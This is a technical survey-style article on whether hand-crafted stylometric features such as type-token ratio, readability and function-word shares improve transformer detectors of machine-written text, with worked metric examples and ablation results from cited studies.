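# Whether hand-crafted stylometric features improve neural detectors of machine-written text

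## Neural detectors, stylometric features and the question

Machine-written text is text that a language model, called its generator, has produced. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Schools and publishers use detectors to check essays and manuscripts, online platforms use them in moderation, and dataset builders use them to keep machine-written text out of collections of human writing. Most neural detectors are transformers, the type of network also used in language models, and are trained on examples labelled "human" or "machine". Many researchers add stylometric features, which are numbers that a hand-written rule computes from the text, such as its average sentence length or the share of distinct words. Researchers who add these features often report better results, but others find that they do not improve a network that already takes the text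 itself as input.

A false positive, in which a detector flags a human-written text as machine-written, can lead to an academic penalty for a student. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, note that Turnitin, which sells one of the most widely used detectors, reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents. Even at a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 out of a million human-written essays.

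### How a fine-tuned detector works

A transformer encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Common encoders in this field are BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Their developers first train them on large amounts of ordinary text, with tasks such as filling in a hidden word or spotting a swapped one. The vectors therefore carry much information about language before anyone trains the network on detection examples.

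To score a text, the program cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special classification token, usually written CLS, at the front. Layer by layer, the encoder updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. The final CLS vector serves as a summary of the whole text, and this summary is the text's representation. A linear layer multiplies each number in the representation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. The logistic function σ then squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

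p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Finally, the program labels the text machine-written if p is at or above a threshold.

Training shows the network labelled texts and penalises confident mistakes. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log p for a machine text and −log(1 − p) for a human one, so the penalty for a machine text is about 0.1 if it scores 0.9 and about 2.3 if it scores 0.1. After each batch of texts, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. It changes the encoder's weights as well as those of the linear layer, and this further training of an already trained encoder is called "fine-tuning".

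Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a plain detector with RoBERTa as the encoder and no parts specific to detection. It roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors reported with four recent benchmarks. On the benchmark of academic peer reviews, with a threshold that flagged only one human review in a thousand, it caught 100% of the reviews written by GPT-4o, compared with 63.5% for Anchor, the detector designed for that benchmark. Any addition to a plain detector therefore has to improve on a strong baseline.

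### Stylometry and combined detectors

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. It grew out of authorship attribution, the task of identifying who wrote a text. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites Mosteller and Wallace, who in 1963 used word counts to predict the authorship of historical documents. The method assumes that writers have habits, such as preferring certain small words or long sentences, that persist when the subject changes. Later researchers used richer sets of features to identify cybercriminals on forums and to estimate a writer's age. Detecting machine-written text looks like the same task, with a language model as the suspected author.

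A stylometric classifier can work from the features alone. Pudasaini and colleagues computed 38 of them per text, from punctuation counts to grammatical errors, while El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, used 284. Combined detectors, which pass the features and the transformer's representation to the final classifier, remain common. *M-DAIGT* (2025) describes a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same data, and two of the four teams that submitted system descriptions had built combined detectors. One joined the encoder ELECTRA to four numbers: word count, average sentence length, average word length and the share of distinct words. The other joined DeBERTa to nine features. The natural comparison for such a system is a plain detector, which is the same transformer trained in the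 same way without the features.

### Overfitting and distribution shift

An in-domain test uses texts of the same kinds, and from the same generators, as the training data. Under distribution shift, the test texts differ from the training texts in subject, genre, generator, prompt or editing. Detectors in use face this shift constantly, since nobody can collect training examples of every kind of writing and from every new model.

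Neural detectors risk overfitting, which means learning regularities peculiar to their training texts. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to separate human Wikipedia articles from ones written by ChatGPT. It classified 99.7% of further such articles correctly. On texts from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, accuracy fell to 48.2%, slightly below chance, although ChatGPT was still the generator. The WikiHow test set held 500 human and 500 machine texts, and the detector caught only one of the machine texts. The published precision implies that it flagged 20 texts in all, 19 of them human. The network had evidently learned very little about ChatGPT's writing beyond its encyclopedia entries.

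The generators in that experiment are old, but the mechanism does not depend on them. Schuster and colleagues describe an earlier case, a neural classifier from 2019 that gave machine-written text a more "human" score after random changes. It had fitted the patterns in its generator's output, and any departure from them moved the score towards human. Hand-written features do not guarantee protection either. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on stylistic features alone, using the same Wikipedia articles, and its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 56.2% on WikiHow.

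### Measuring a detector

Much of the disagreement about stylometric features comes from researchers reporting different measures. In an invented test set of 100 human and 100 machine texts, two detectors, A and B, rank the texts in exactly the same order. The table groups the texts into four bands, from lowest to highest score.

| Band | Human texts | Machine texts | Score from A | Score from B |
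|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second | 30 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Third | 8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Highest | 2 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, detector A flags the top two bands, which contain 90 machine texts and 10 human ones. Detector B flags the top three bands, which contain 98 machine texts and 40 human ones.

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly, which is 90% for A and 79% for B. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags, here 10% and 40%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of human texts classified correctly and the share of machine texts classified correctly. It equals plain accuracy in this example because the two classes are the same size, but in real test sets they often are not. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*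 (2026) reports 12,583 human texts and 66,183 machine texts in the English part of M4. A program that labelled every one of these texts "machine" would reach 84% accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the machine and human classes. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. For the machine class, precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and recall is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. Detector B has a precision of 98/138, or 71%, and a recall of 98%, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 for the human class is 0.74, so its macro F1 is 0.78, compared with 0.90 for Detector A.

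AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across the table's 10,000 possible pairs of one human and one machine text, the AUROC is 0.942 for both detectors. The values are equal because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is the same for both. Detector B ranks texts as well as A does, but its threshold of 0.5 is badly placed. With a threshold of 0.7, B would make exactly the same decisions as A.

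Many papers also report the true-positive rate (recall on machine texts) at a fixed false-positive rate. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of human texts, then counts the machine texts it catches. In the table, at a false-positive rate of 2%, both detectors catch 60 machine texts. This measure suits uses in which false accusations are especially harmful, but it depends on a few of the highest-scoring human texts, so it varies more than the other measures from one training run to the next.

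El Attar and colleagues trained detectors on texts from ten domains and 30 generators, then tested them on four new domains with text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. Longformer, a transformer encoder for long texts, had an AUROC of 0.892 and a macro F1 of 0.703. A linear classifier on the 284 stylometric features had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.883, but its macro F1 was 11 points higher, at 0.811. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks texts, while macro F1 also depends on its threshold. Much of the difference in macro F1 therefore probably comes from where the network's threshold sits, rather than from information in the features that the network lacks.

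A small amount of labelled data can remedy that problem. *MAGE* (2023), which introduced the benchmark that El Attar and colleagues extended, reports a similar problem with Longformer. Moving the decision boundary using 0.1% of the in-domain data, as few as four texts for one domain, notably improved detection. On GPT-4 text from new domains, the adjusted detector reached an average recall (balanced accuracy) of 86.54%. Researchers may therefore credit added features with a gain that a handful of labelled texts could have produced.

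A detector can rank texts well and still assign high machine probabilities to many human texts. Shen and colleagues trained their plain detector on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The average AUROC was 0.934, but 60.4% of the human texts received a machine probability of 0.95 or more, and at a 1% false-positive rate the detector caught only 58.8% of machine texts. In other cases the ranking itself fails. Their peer-review detector had an AUROC of 1.000 on its own benchmark but only 0.533 on MAGE, which is close to chance and can't be fixed by changing the threshold.

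A threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed false-positive rate. On RAID, a large benchmark for detectors, *Who Writes What* (2025) lists false-positive rates at that threshold of 15.8% for a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT text and 3.48% for RADAR, another neural detector. *RAID* (2024) reports that neural detectors' false-positive rates at common default thresholds often exceed 10% and never fall below 1%. *IdeaLens* (2026) set its threshold to flag 1% of 80,000 human documents, then measured the actual rate on every new test set, because a threshold that fits one kind of human writing may not fit another.

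### Three questions and two positions

Whether stylometric features improve a neural detector is three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether they raise accuracy on in-domain tests, where there is often little room for improvement. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers*, plain RoBERTa already reaches 99.54% balanced accuracy on ordinary question-and-answer texts from its own benchmark, though only 86.58% on paraphrased, summarised and translated ones. The second is whether the features help under distribution shift, where plain detectors lose the most accuracy. The third is whether they help more than other uses of the same effort, such as a larger encoder, more varied training texts or a better threshold.

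Supporters of hand-crafted features argue that they supply stable signals that a network misses because it fits whatever happens to separate its training texts. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* takes this position and reports that adding 30 features to BERT raised its average balanced accuracy across five unfamiliar domains from 79.6% to 81.9%. El Attar and colleagues offer partial support, finding that lexical richness (how varied a text's vocabulary is) stayed informative across generators and domains, while the value of most other features depended heavily on context.

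The opposing view is that a good network already has these signals. Schuster and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a neural detector with enough data learns patterns of style without anyone defining them. The features may also be less stable than their advocates hope. One of Pudasaini and colleagues' feature-based classifiers dropped from an F1 of 96.94% on its own benchmark to 67.23% on another. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) state the opposing view most bluntly. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, which came five months after *Feature-Augmented Transformers* and has the same lead author, they attached 30 features to a larger encoder, used about ten times as much training data, and judged the features "inert in distribution and harmful outside it". They did find an exception on M4GT-Bench, an external benchmark, where the share of machine texts caught rose by about three points with the features.

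## Choosing and computing the features

Most stylometric features start from word counts, so computing them requires deciding what counts as a word. Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, use the sentence "I saw a man with a saw". It has seven tokens, meaning running words rather than the word pieces a transformer reads. It has five types, or distinct words, because "a" and "saw" both occur twice. Reducing words to their dictionary forms gives six distinct words, because the first "saw" becomes "see".

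### Vocabulary

The simplest measure of lexical richness is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of types V divided by the number of tokens N:

TTR = V / N

The example sentence has a TTR of 5/7, or 0.71. A high value means little repetition. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers their TTR, so many researchers prefer the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR). A program slides a window of fixed size along the text one word at a time, computes the TTR inside each window and averages the results. With a window of five words, the example sentence has three windows, with TTRs of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so its MATTR is 0.87. Real windows are much longer. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026), for example, uses 500 words. Two MATTRs are comparable only if they were computed with the same window size.

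Yule's K measures repetition directly. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) gives the formula as

K = 10,000 × (Σ r²V_r − N) / N²

where V_r is the number of types that occur exactly r times and the sum runs over every r. The bracket counts the ordered pairs of positions in the text that hold the same word. K is therefore roughly the chance, multiplied by 10,000, that two words drawn at random from the text are the same. In the example sentence three words occur once and two occur twice, so the sum is 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11, the bracket is 4, and K is 10,000 × 4/49, or 816. K rises with repetition, whereas TTR falls. It also depends less on length, because the chance of drawing the same word twice does not shrink automatically as a text grows.

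Words that occur only once in a text, or hapax legomena, indicate how often a writer uses a new word. A program can report their number, V₁, or their share of the tokens. Honoré's H combines V₁ with the text's length in tokens, N, and its number of distinct words, V: H = 100 × log N / (1 − V₁/V).

### Grammar, function words and punctuation

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the share of tokens with each label is a feature. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, which produces a tree for each sentence. In "I fixed the bike on Sunday", the root of the tree is "fixed", "bike" depends on "fixed", and "the" depends on "bike". Dependency depth is the largest number of links between the root and any word, which is two in this sentence. Maurer (2026) defines depth this way in *elfen*, and also defines related measures such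 as the branching factor, the average number of words that depend directly on a word.

English forms most passives from "be" and a past participle, as in "should be replaced". But "was tired" can have the same form without being a passive, so a program needs the parser's labels as well as the words to identify passives.

Authorship researchers have long counted function words (articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs). The remaining tokens are nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and their share of the text is called lexical density. Labbé and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of US presidents in which average lexical density ranged only from 41.5% (Wilson) to 50.3% (Eisenhower).

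Punctuation features count each mark separately or all marks together, usually per word or per sentence. *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (Kumarage, Garland and colleagues, 2023) counts eleven marks, including @ and #, which have special uses on Twitter.

### Readability and sentence length

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is to read. Flesch Reading Ease gives higher scores to easier texts:

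Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

One extra word per sentence lowers the score by about one point, while one extra syllable in every ten words lowers it by about 8.5, so word length usually matters more. The Gunning fog index runs the other way and estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

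Average sentence length is already part of both formulas. Variation in sentence length, which some papers call burstiness, is a separate feature. The usual measure is the standard deviation, the typical distance between a sentence's length and the average.

### Two passages compared

The following invented passages are both 46 words long. The first is in a plain human manner:

> I fixed the bike on Sunday. It took all day. The chain was fine, but the back wheel had a bad wobble, and I didn't own the right tool, so I borrowed one from Pete, who wanted it back by six. It mostly rides well now.

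The second is in a typical chatbot manner:

Repairing a bicycle can be rewarding and practical. Carefully inspecting the chain, wheels, and brakes can help you find potential problems and improve the bike's overall performance. Regular maintenance also makes the bike safer and more reliable, and promptly replacing worn parts keeps the ride smooth.

| Feature | Plain passage | Chatbot-style passage |
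|---|---|---|
| Types | 38 | 39 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words used once | 34 | 35 |
| Yule's K | 123 | 104 |
| Function words | 50% | 37% |
| Commas | 4 | 4 |
| Passive verbs | 0 | 1 |
| Sentences | 5 | 4 |
| Words per sentence | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 11.0 | 3.6 |
| Syllables per word | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 101.9 | 26.0 |
| Gunning fog | 3.7 | 18.5 |

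The plain passage has 52 syllables and the chatbot-style passage has 92, which gives these Flesch scores:

Plain: 206.835 − 1.015 × 9.2 − 84.6 × 52/46 = 101.9

Chatbot-style: 206.835 − 1.015 × 11.5 − 84.6 × 92/46 = 26.0

Word length accounts for about 74 of the 76 points between the two passages' scores. The plain passage scores above 100 because the formula does not cap scores there, although Kumarage and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 100. The passages also differ clearly in their function words and in the spread of their sentence lengths. They differ little on the vocabulary measures, and one more repeated word in the chatbot-style passage would make the two type-token ratios equal.

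Even a simple formula can be computed in different ways. The fog index of 18.5 counts every word of three or more syllables. Gunning's original rule leaves out verbs that reach three syllables only through the ending "-ed" or "-es", which removes "enhances" and lowers the index to 17.6. Some later versions also leave out words that reach three syllables only through "-ing", which removes "repairing", "rewarding" and "inspecting" and lowers the index to 15.0. A detector trained with one version of a feature and run with another would receive misleading input.

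### Extraction tools

Researchers rarely write all this code themselves. *StyloMetrix* (Okulska, Stetsenko and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source program with 196 features for English. The largest group, of 55, covers verb tenses and modal verbs in the active and passive voice. Another 48 mostly count types of pronoun, and smaller groups cover parts of speech, sentence types, punctuation and habits of social media writing. Nearly every feature is the share of tokens that match a rule, so it lies between 0 and 1. The program can also save a file that lists the tokens each rule matched, so a researcher can check, for example, whether the verbs counted as passive really are passive.

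The newer elfen offers 1,061 features in eleven areas and works in 80 languages, although not every feature is available in each. Of these features, 798 count grammatical categories such as plural nouns, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. El Attar and colleagues used elfen and kept only 58 features of this kind after dropping those with the same value in every text. The package also has 26 measures of lexical richness and 11 of readability. Maurer extracted all the features for 12,032 exam questions in about 15 minutes on a laptop. With the same parser, elfen was on average 21.8% faster than *LFTK* (2023), an earlier Python package that extracted 220 features in the comparison.

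A researcher can also let a program pick the features instead of using a linguist's fixed list. In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) counted short sequences of words, part-of-speech labels and grammatical links, which gave them 4,594 features. In their earlier experiments, classifiers using such sequences consistently scored higher than classifiers using the 195 features they took from StyloMetrix, but the sequences are harder to interpret.

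Even users of the same package can define a feature differently. Maurer describes long words as those with more than six characters, whereas El Attar and colleagues say more than five. A paper that reports features should therefore give the software version and the exact definitions.

### Text length and the making of a dataset

The best-known fault of the type-token ratio is that it falls as a text gets longer. In the plain passage above it is 1.00 over the first 10 words, 0.90 over the first 20 and 0.83 over all 46. The writer's vocabulary did not become poorer. Common words such as "the" simply came round again. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives the rate of decline for long texts from Heaps' law, an empirical rule that vocabulary grows more slowly than length:

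TTR = α × N^(β − 1), with β below 1

If β were 0.7, a text ten times as long would have half the TTR.

Labbé and colleagues show how much text length can distort a comparison of TTRs. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, Trump used 1,184 types in 8,064 tokens and Biden used 1,193 types in 6,729 tokens, so Trump's TTR was 17% lower. They estimate that Trump would have used 1,062 types in a speech as short as Biden's, 11% fewer than Biden. More than a third of the gap in TTR therefore came from length.

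Some corrections for text length introduce errors. One approach estimates how many types a shorter sample would contain if a program drew its words at random. For Trump's side of the debate, this estimate was more than 10% too high around the middle, because words tied to a subject cluster where that subject comes up. MATTR avoids the problem by keeping the words in their original order. Okulska and colleagues say that StyloMetrix features do not depend on length because the program divides them by the number of tokens. That is reasonable for the share of nouns, but StyloMetrix also includes type-token ratios, which fall in longer texts because of that division.

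Length matters so much in detection because it often reflects how the dataset was built. Human reviews and forum posts can be any length, while the prompt, the generator or an output limit determines the length of machine texts. If the machine texts in a training set are mostly short, a classifier can learn to label short texts as machine-written and score well on test texts built in the same way. El Attar and colleagues left the numbers of tokens, sentences, characters, lemmas and syllables as raw totals. They also found that length features account for most of the differences between their human text domains. Word count was also one of the four features in a combined detector from the M-DAIGT competition. A researcher can check for the problem by training a classifier on word count alone and seeing whether it predicts the label much better than chance.

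Longer texts tend to contain more of any given kind of word, and dividing counts by length removes part of this problem. For example, El Attar and colleagues print a human Yelp review with 64 strongly positive words and a machine-written counterpart with 21. The human review is also longer, so one cannot tell from the totals alone which is more positive.

A feature can also depend on the rest of the dataset. One of the three lexical-richness features in El Attar and colleagues' study is the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in its data split (training, validation or test). Their main training split has about 343,000 texts and the test split about 60,000. A moderately rare word is more likely to be unique in the smaller split, so the same text would get a higher value there. A deployed detector that receives a single essay has no split to count in. This complicates their finding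 that lexical richness transfers well, since the feature partly measures the collection around a text. Counting words against a fixed reference list of word frequencies would avoid this problem.

### Parser errors, short texts and cleaning

Errors made by the parser carry over into features built on grammar. Okulska and colleagues give the example "Diego's trying to splash water onto her back", in which the parser labelled the "'s" as part of a passive verb. They found that contractions caused errors and that accuracy fell as sentences grew longer. Maurer warns that programs that split text into words may fail on dialects and non-standard spelling. Informal human prose contains more contractions and unusual spellings than a chatbot's standard English, so some apparent differences in grammar may be differences in how often the parser fails. A detector could use those differences, but it would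 then treat some groups of human writers differently from others.

Short texts give noisy values even when they are parsed correctly. Changing "bike" to "bicycle" in the plain passage would lower its Flesch score by 3.7 points. Putting a full stop before "so I borrowed" would cut the standard deviation of its sentence lengths from 11.0 to 6.1. A tweet may contain only one sentence, so the standard deviation would be zero whoever wrote it.

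Even measures that correct for length need texts of a minimum length. MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average length of the runs of words over which the TTR stays above a set value. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study in which MTLD was less sensitive to length than TTR for texts of at least 100 tokens, but the paper set its minimum at 30 tokens because some of its texts were so short. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* dropped texts with fewer than 10 words or 50 characters. That cutoff prevents some computing errors but is far too low for stable values, as the 46-word passages show.

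Cleaning a text before computing its features can remove the stylistic evidence they are meant to measure. Many text-processing pipelines convert text to lower case, strip punctuation and delete common words, which helps to identify a text's topic but removes much of its style. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies*, for instance, computes its raw TTR after deleting common words. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* keeps punctuation, capital letters and common words. Its cleaning standardises only characters and spacing, though it may also strip web-page code.

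Even standardising spaces involves a trade-off. Ochab and colleagues found that stray spaces can come from human typing mistakes or from faults in generating or processing the data. If one source's texts all contain double spaces because of how someone downloaded them, a detector will learn the spacing instead of the style. Removing extra spaces prevents this but erases the genuine mistakes. Either way, human and machine texts must go through the same cleaning.

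### Scaling and missing values

Features can have very different ranges. A Flesch score may be 60, for example, while a share of function words is 0.45. Many classifiers give more influence to features with larger numbers, so researchers first put the features on a common scale. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If the training texts had a mean Flesch score of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, the chatbot-style passage's 26.0 would become −2.3. El Attar and colleagues scaled their features this way. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* instead uses the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. A few extreme texts, such as a page with no full stops that counts as one 2,000-word sentence, barely affect either measure.

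The mean or median must come from the training texts alone, and the program applies the same values to every later text. Recomputing them on a test set would use information about the whole set, which a detector in use would not have because it sees one text at a time. It could also hide a real difference between the test and training texts, for example by making a collection of unusually simple texts look average.

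Some features are undefined for some texts. In the first ten words of the plain passage, every word occurs once, so V₁ equals V and computing Honoré's H requires dividing by zero. The machine-written Yelp review mentioned above has no average anger score because none of its words appears in the anger lexicon. El Attar and colleagues filled such gaps with a typical value: the most common value for yes-or-no features, the median for whole numbers, and the mean or median for other numbers. This lets the classifier run, but it gives a review with no words from the anger lexicon a typical anger score.

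*Feature-Augmented Transformers* replaces missing and infinite values with zero after extraction. If this happens after median scaling, zero represents the median training text, but if it happens before, a Flesch score of zero represents extremely difficult text. A yes-or-no feature recording whether the value was missing lets the classifier distinguish real values from filled-in ones.

### Selecting features

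Large feature sets contain many near-duplicates. Flesch and fog both depend on word and sentence length, and several measures of lexical richness are calculated from V and N alone. El Attar and colleagues used their judgement to remove such duplicates before training. They kept Flesch Reading Ease and syllable count as measures of readability, and raw TTR, lexical density and the number of unique words as measures of lexical richness.

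An automatic method ranks features by how well each one separates human from machine-written text. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* starts with 62 features and gives each one two scores. The first, mutual information, measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label (human or machine), and it also captures nonlinear relationships. The second is the strength of the linear correlation between the feature and the label, coded as 0 or 1. The method divides each score by the highest value of that score across all features, averages the two results and keeps the top 30 features. Because it scores features one at a time, it can select several versions of the same measure and miss a feature that is useful only in combination with another.

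Feature selection must use only training data. If a researcher tested 1,061 useless features against the labels of a test set at the usual 5% significance level, about 53 would appear useful by chance. Keeping those 53 and reporting accuracy on the same test set would produce a false gain. Using test results to choose how many features to keep is the same mistake, so that choice needs a separate validation set.

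A selection rule that ignores the labels carries less risk. Ochab and colleagues tried dropping every feature that occurred in fewer than a tenth of their documents, which left 3,264 of the 4,594. This made the detector simpler but not reliably better or worse, since its average score rose from 0.933 to 0.951 on one hidden validation set but fell from 0.921 to 0.915 on the main test set.

### What counts as stylometric

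Stylometric features should measure style, not topic, but large feature sets tend to measure both. Of El Attar and colleagues' 284 features, 132 concern emotion words, psychological ratings of words (such as how concrete they are) or named people, places and organisations. These depend heavily on topic. A news report names more organisations than a short story, whether a person or a machine wrote it. To limit this effect, Ochab and colleagues left names out of their word sequences and counted only the type of name, such as "person" or "place".

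The boundary with scores from a language model matters more for judging a combined detector. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, as split by the model's own tokenizer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token tᵢ given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Generators tend to produce words that language models assign high probability, so low perplexity can be a sign of machine-written text.

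Perplexity is a single number, like TTR, and many papers group both as "hand-crafted" features. This practice predates chatbots. *INFODENS* (2018), a toolkit for text classification, listed perplexity as a hand-crafted feature. Of the 62 features in *Feature-Augmented Transformers*, eight are perplexity statistics from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. The others cover entropy, burstiness, repetition, vocabulary, coherence and readability, along with eight features labelled "stylometric", such as the shares of function words and punctuation.

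Perplexity relies on word probabilities that GPT-2 learned from a huge collection of text, not on a hand-written rule, so it gives a detector knowledge from outside both the text being checked and the detector's own training set. Replacing GPT-2 with another model would change every perplexity score but no TTR. If a detector improves after a researcher adds all 62 features, the improvement may come from the second language model rather than from the measures of style. Only a test that adds the perplexity features and the style measures separately can show which group helped.

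A feature can depend on a neural network and still be stylometric rather than a language-model score. The English version of StyloMetrix relies on a parser built on RoBERTa, the same encoder that many detectors use. The parser identifies the nouns, but a hand-written rule counts them, so the share of nouns is a stylometric feature. The entropy of a text's word frequencies is also stylometric because it needs only counting, whereas entropy calculated from GPT-2's predictions is a language-model score. Similarity between neighbouring sentences can be either, depending on whether a program computes it from the words they share or from a neural network's vectors.

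## What the features achieve on their own

Researchers should measure how well stylometric features detect machine-written text on their own before combining them with a transformer. El Attar and colleagues made the largest such measurement. They took the MAGE benchmark, kept only the machine texts in which a generator had continued the first 30 words of a human text, and added three newer generators. The resulting dataset covers 30 generators from seven families (groups of related models, such as OpenAI's) and ten domains, including news, reviews, stories and scientific writing.

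Their classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). Like the last layer of a neural detector, it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but its inputs are the 284 features. They compared it with Longformer, FastText and GLTR, all trained on the same texts. FastText learns from pairs of neighbouring words, and GLTR counts how many of a text's tokens are among GPT-2's most likely predictions. The in-domain test used the ten training domains and all 30 generators. The test on unfamiliar text used news articles, conversations, film reviews and medical abstracts, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol as the generators.

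| Detector | In-domain macro F1 | In-domain AUROC | Unfamiliar macro F1 | Unfamiliar balanced accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.634 |
| GLTR | 0.458 | 0.729 | 0.498 | 0.569 | 0.624 |
| Longformer | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.892 |
| Linear SVM on 284 features | 0.832 | 0.969 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.883 |

In-domain, Longformer is ahead on both measures. On unfamiliar text the features lead only on the two measures that depend on a threshold.

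### How much of the advantage is the threshold

A rough calculation shows how much the threshold can explain. Suppose that the scores of human texts and machine texts each follow a bell curve, that both curves have the same spread, and that their centres lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and best possible balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Longformer's AUROC of 0.892 corresponds to a *d* of 1.75, which would allow a balanced accuracy of about 81%. It actually reached 71.7%. The AUROC of the feature-based classifier would allow about 80%, and it reached 81.2%. (It can exceed the estimate because real scores do not follow perfect bell curves.) So the SVM's threshold was already about as good as its ranking allowed, while Longformer lost around nine points to a badly placed one.

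El Attar and colleagues kept Longformer's default threshold instead of adjusting it as *MAGE* had. On GPT-4 text, the features reached a macro F1 of 0.828, while *MAGE* reported a balanced accuracy of 86.5% for the adjusted Longformer on the same four domains. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the original Longformer also trained on texts from other kinds of prompt, but they don't suggest that the features would beat an adjusted Longformer.

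Performance also varied widely between domains. On news articles, the feature-based classifier ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 for GPT-4 and 1.000 for GPT-5.6-sol. On conversations, AUROC was 0.828 and 0.758, respectively, and macro F1 was below 0.5 for both generators. Across all four domains, AUROC fell from 0.923 for GPT-4 to 0.843 for GPT-5.6-sol, so the newer generator was considerably harder to detect.

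### New generator families and new domains

Further experiments changed the generator family and the domain separately. The SVM's macro F1 averaged 0.741 when it trained and tested on the same family, but 0.624 when it trained on the other six families instead. The score fell most for EleutherAI's models, from 0.881 to 0.527, and rose for OpenAI's models, from 0.555 to 0.610.

Leaving out a domain had a similar effect. The average fell from 0.903 to 0.800, with the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.698, on a collection of very short stories. The score on scientific writing rose slightly. When both the domain and the family were new, macro F1 averaged 0.602.

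The ranking held up much better. Average AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.957 for new families, from 0.986 to 0.964 for new domains, and to 0.951 when both were new. A linear classifier on hand-written features therefore has misplaced thresholds, as neural networks do. Class balance probably lowers the family scores further. The test data contain about 29,000 human texts and 31,000 machine texts across all seven families. If each family was tested against all the human texts, machine texts were a small minority, and even a modest false-positive rate would produce a low F1 for the machine class.

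### Most of the features overfit

El Attar and colleagues sorted their features into eleven groups and retrained the SVM without one group at a time. They also removed groups cumulatively until only one was left. The lexical richness group, which contains just three features, had a far larger effect than any other group.

| Features used | In-domain macro F1 | Unfamiliar macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 284 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
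| All except the three for lexical richness | 0.689 | 0.575 |
| Only the three for lexical richness | 0.780 | 0.894 |

Adding the other 281 features to these three raises the in-domain score by five points but lowers the score on unfamiliar text by eight. With the extra hand-crafted features, the SVM overfit to the training domains. It gave weight to differences, such as those in grammar and emotion words, that separated the classes in those domains but not in the new ones.

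Removing one feature group at a time gave consistent results. On unfamiliar text, dropping any one of seven other groups improved macro F1. The largest gain, 2.9 points, came from dropping the 58 features for grammatical categories such as tense and number. Apart from lexical richness, only the part-of-speech features were clearly worth keeping, and removing them lowered macro F1 by 1.2 points.

The highest score on unfamiliar text, 0.899, should be read with caution. It came after the researchers removed four feature groups in an order they had chosen from results on the same test set. This is less of a problem for the three-feature result, because lexical richness was also by far the most important group in-domain, so a researcher could have picked it without seeing the new texts. The ablation results also need caution because they are in macro F1, which depends on the threshold. Some of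 the fall to 0.575 and some of the rise to 0.894 may reflect a shift in all the scores rather than a change in how well the SVM ranks texts.

### Lexical richness and text length

The three features are the type-token ratio (TTR), lexical density and the number of words unique within a data split. In the paper's examples, however, the third feature is the number of words that occur once in the text.

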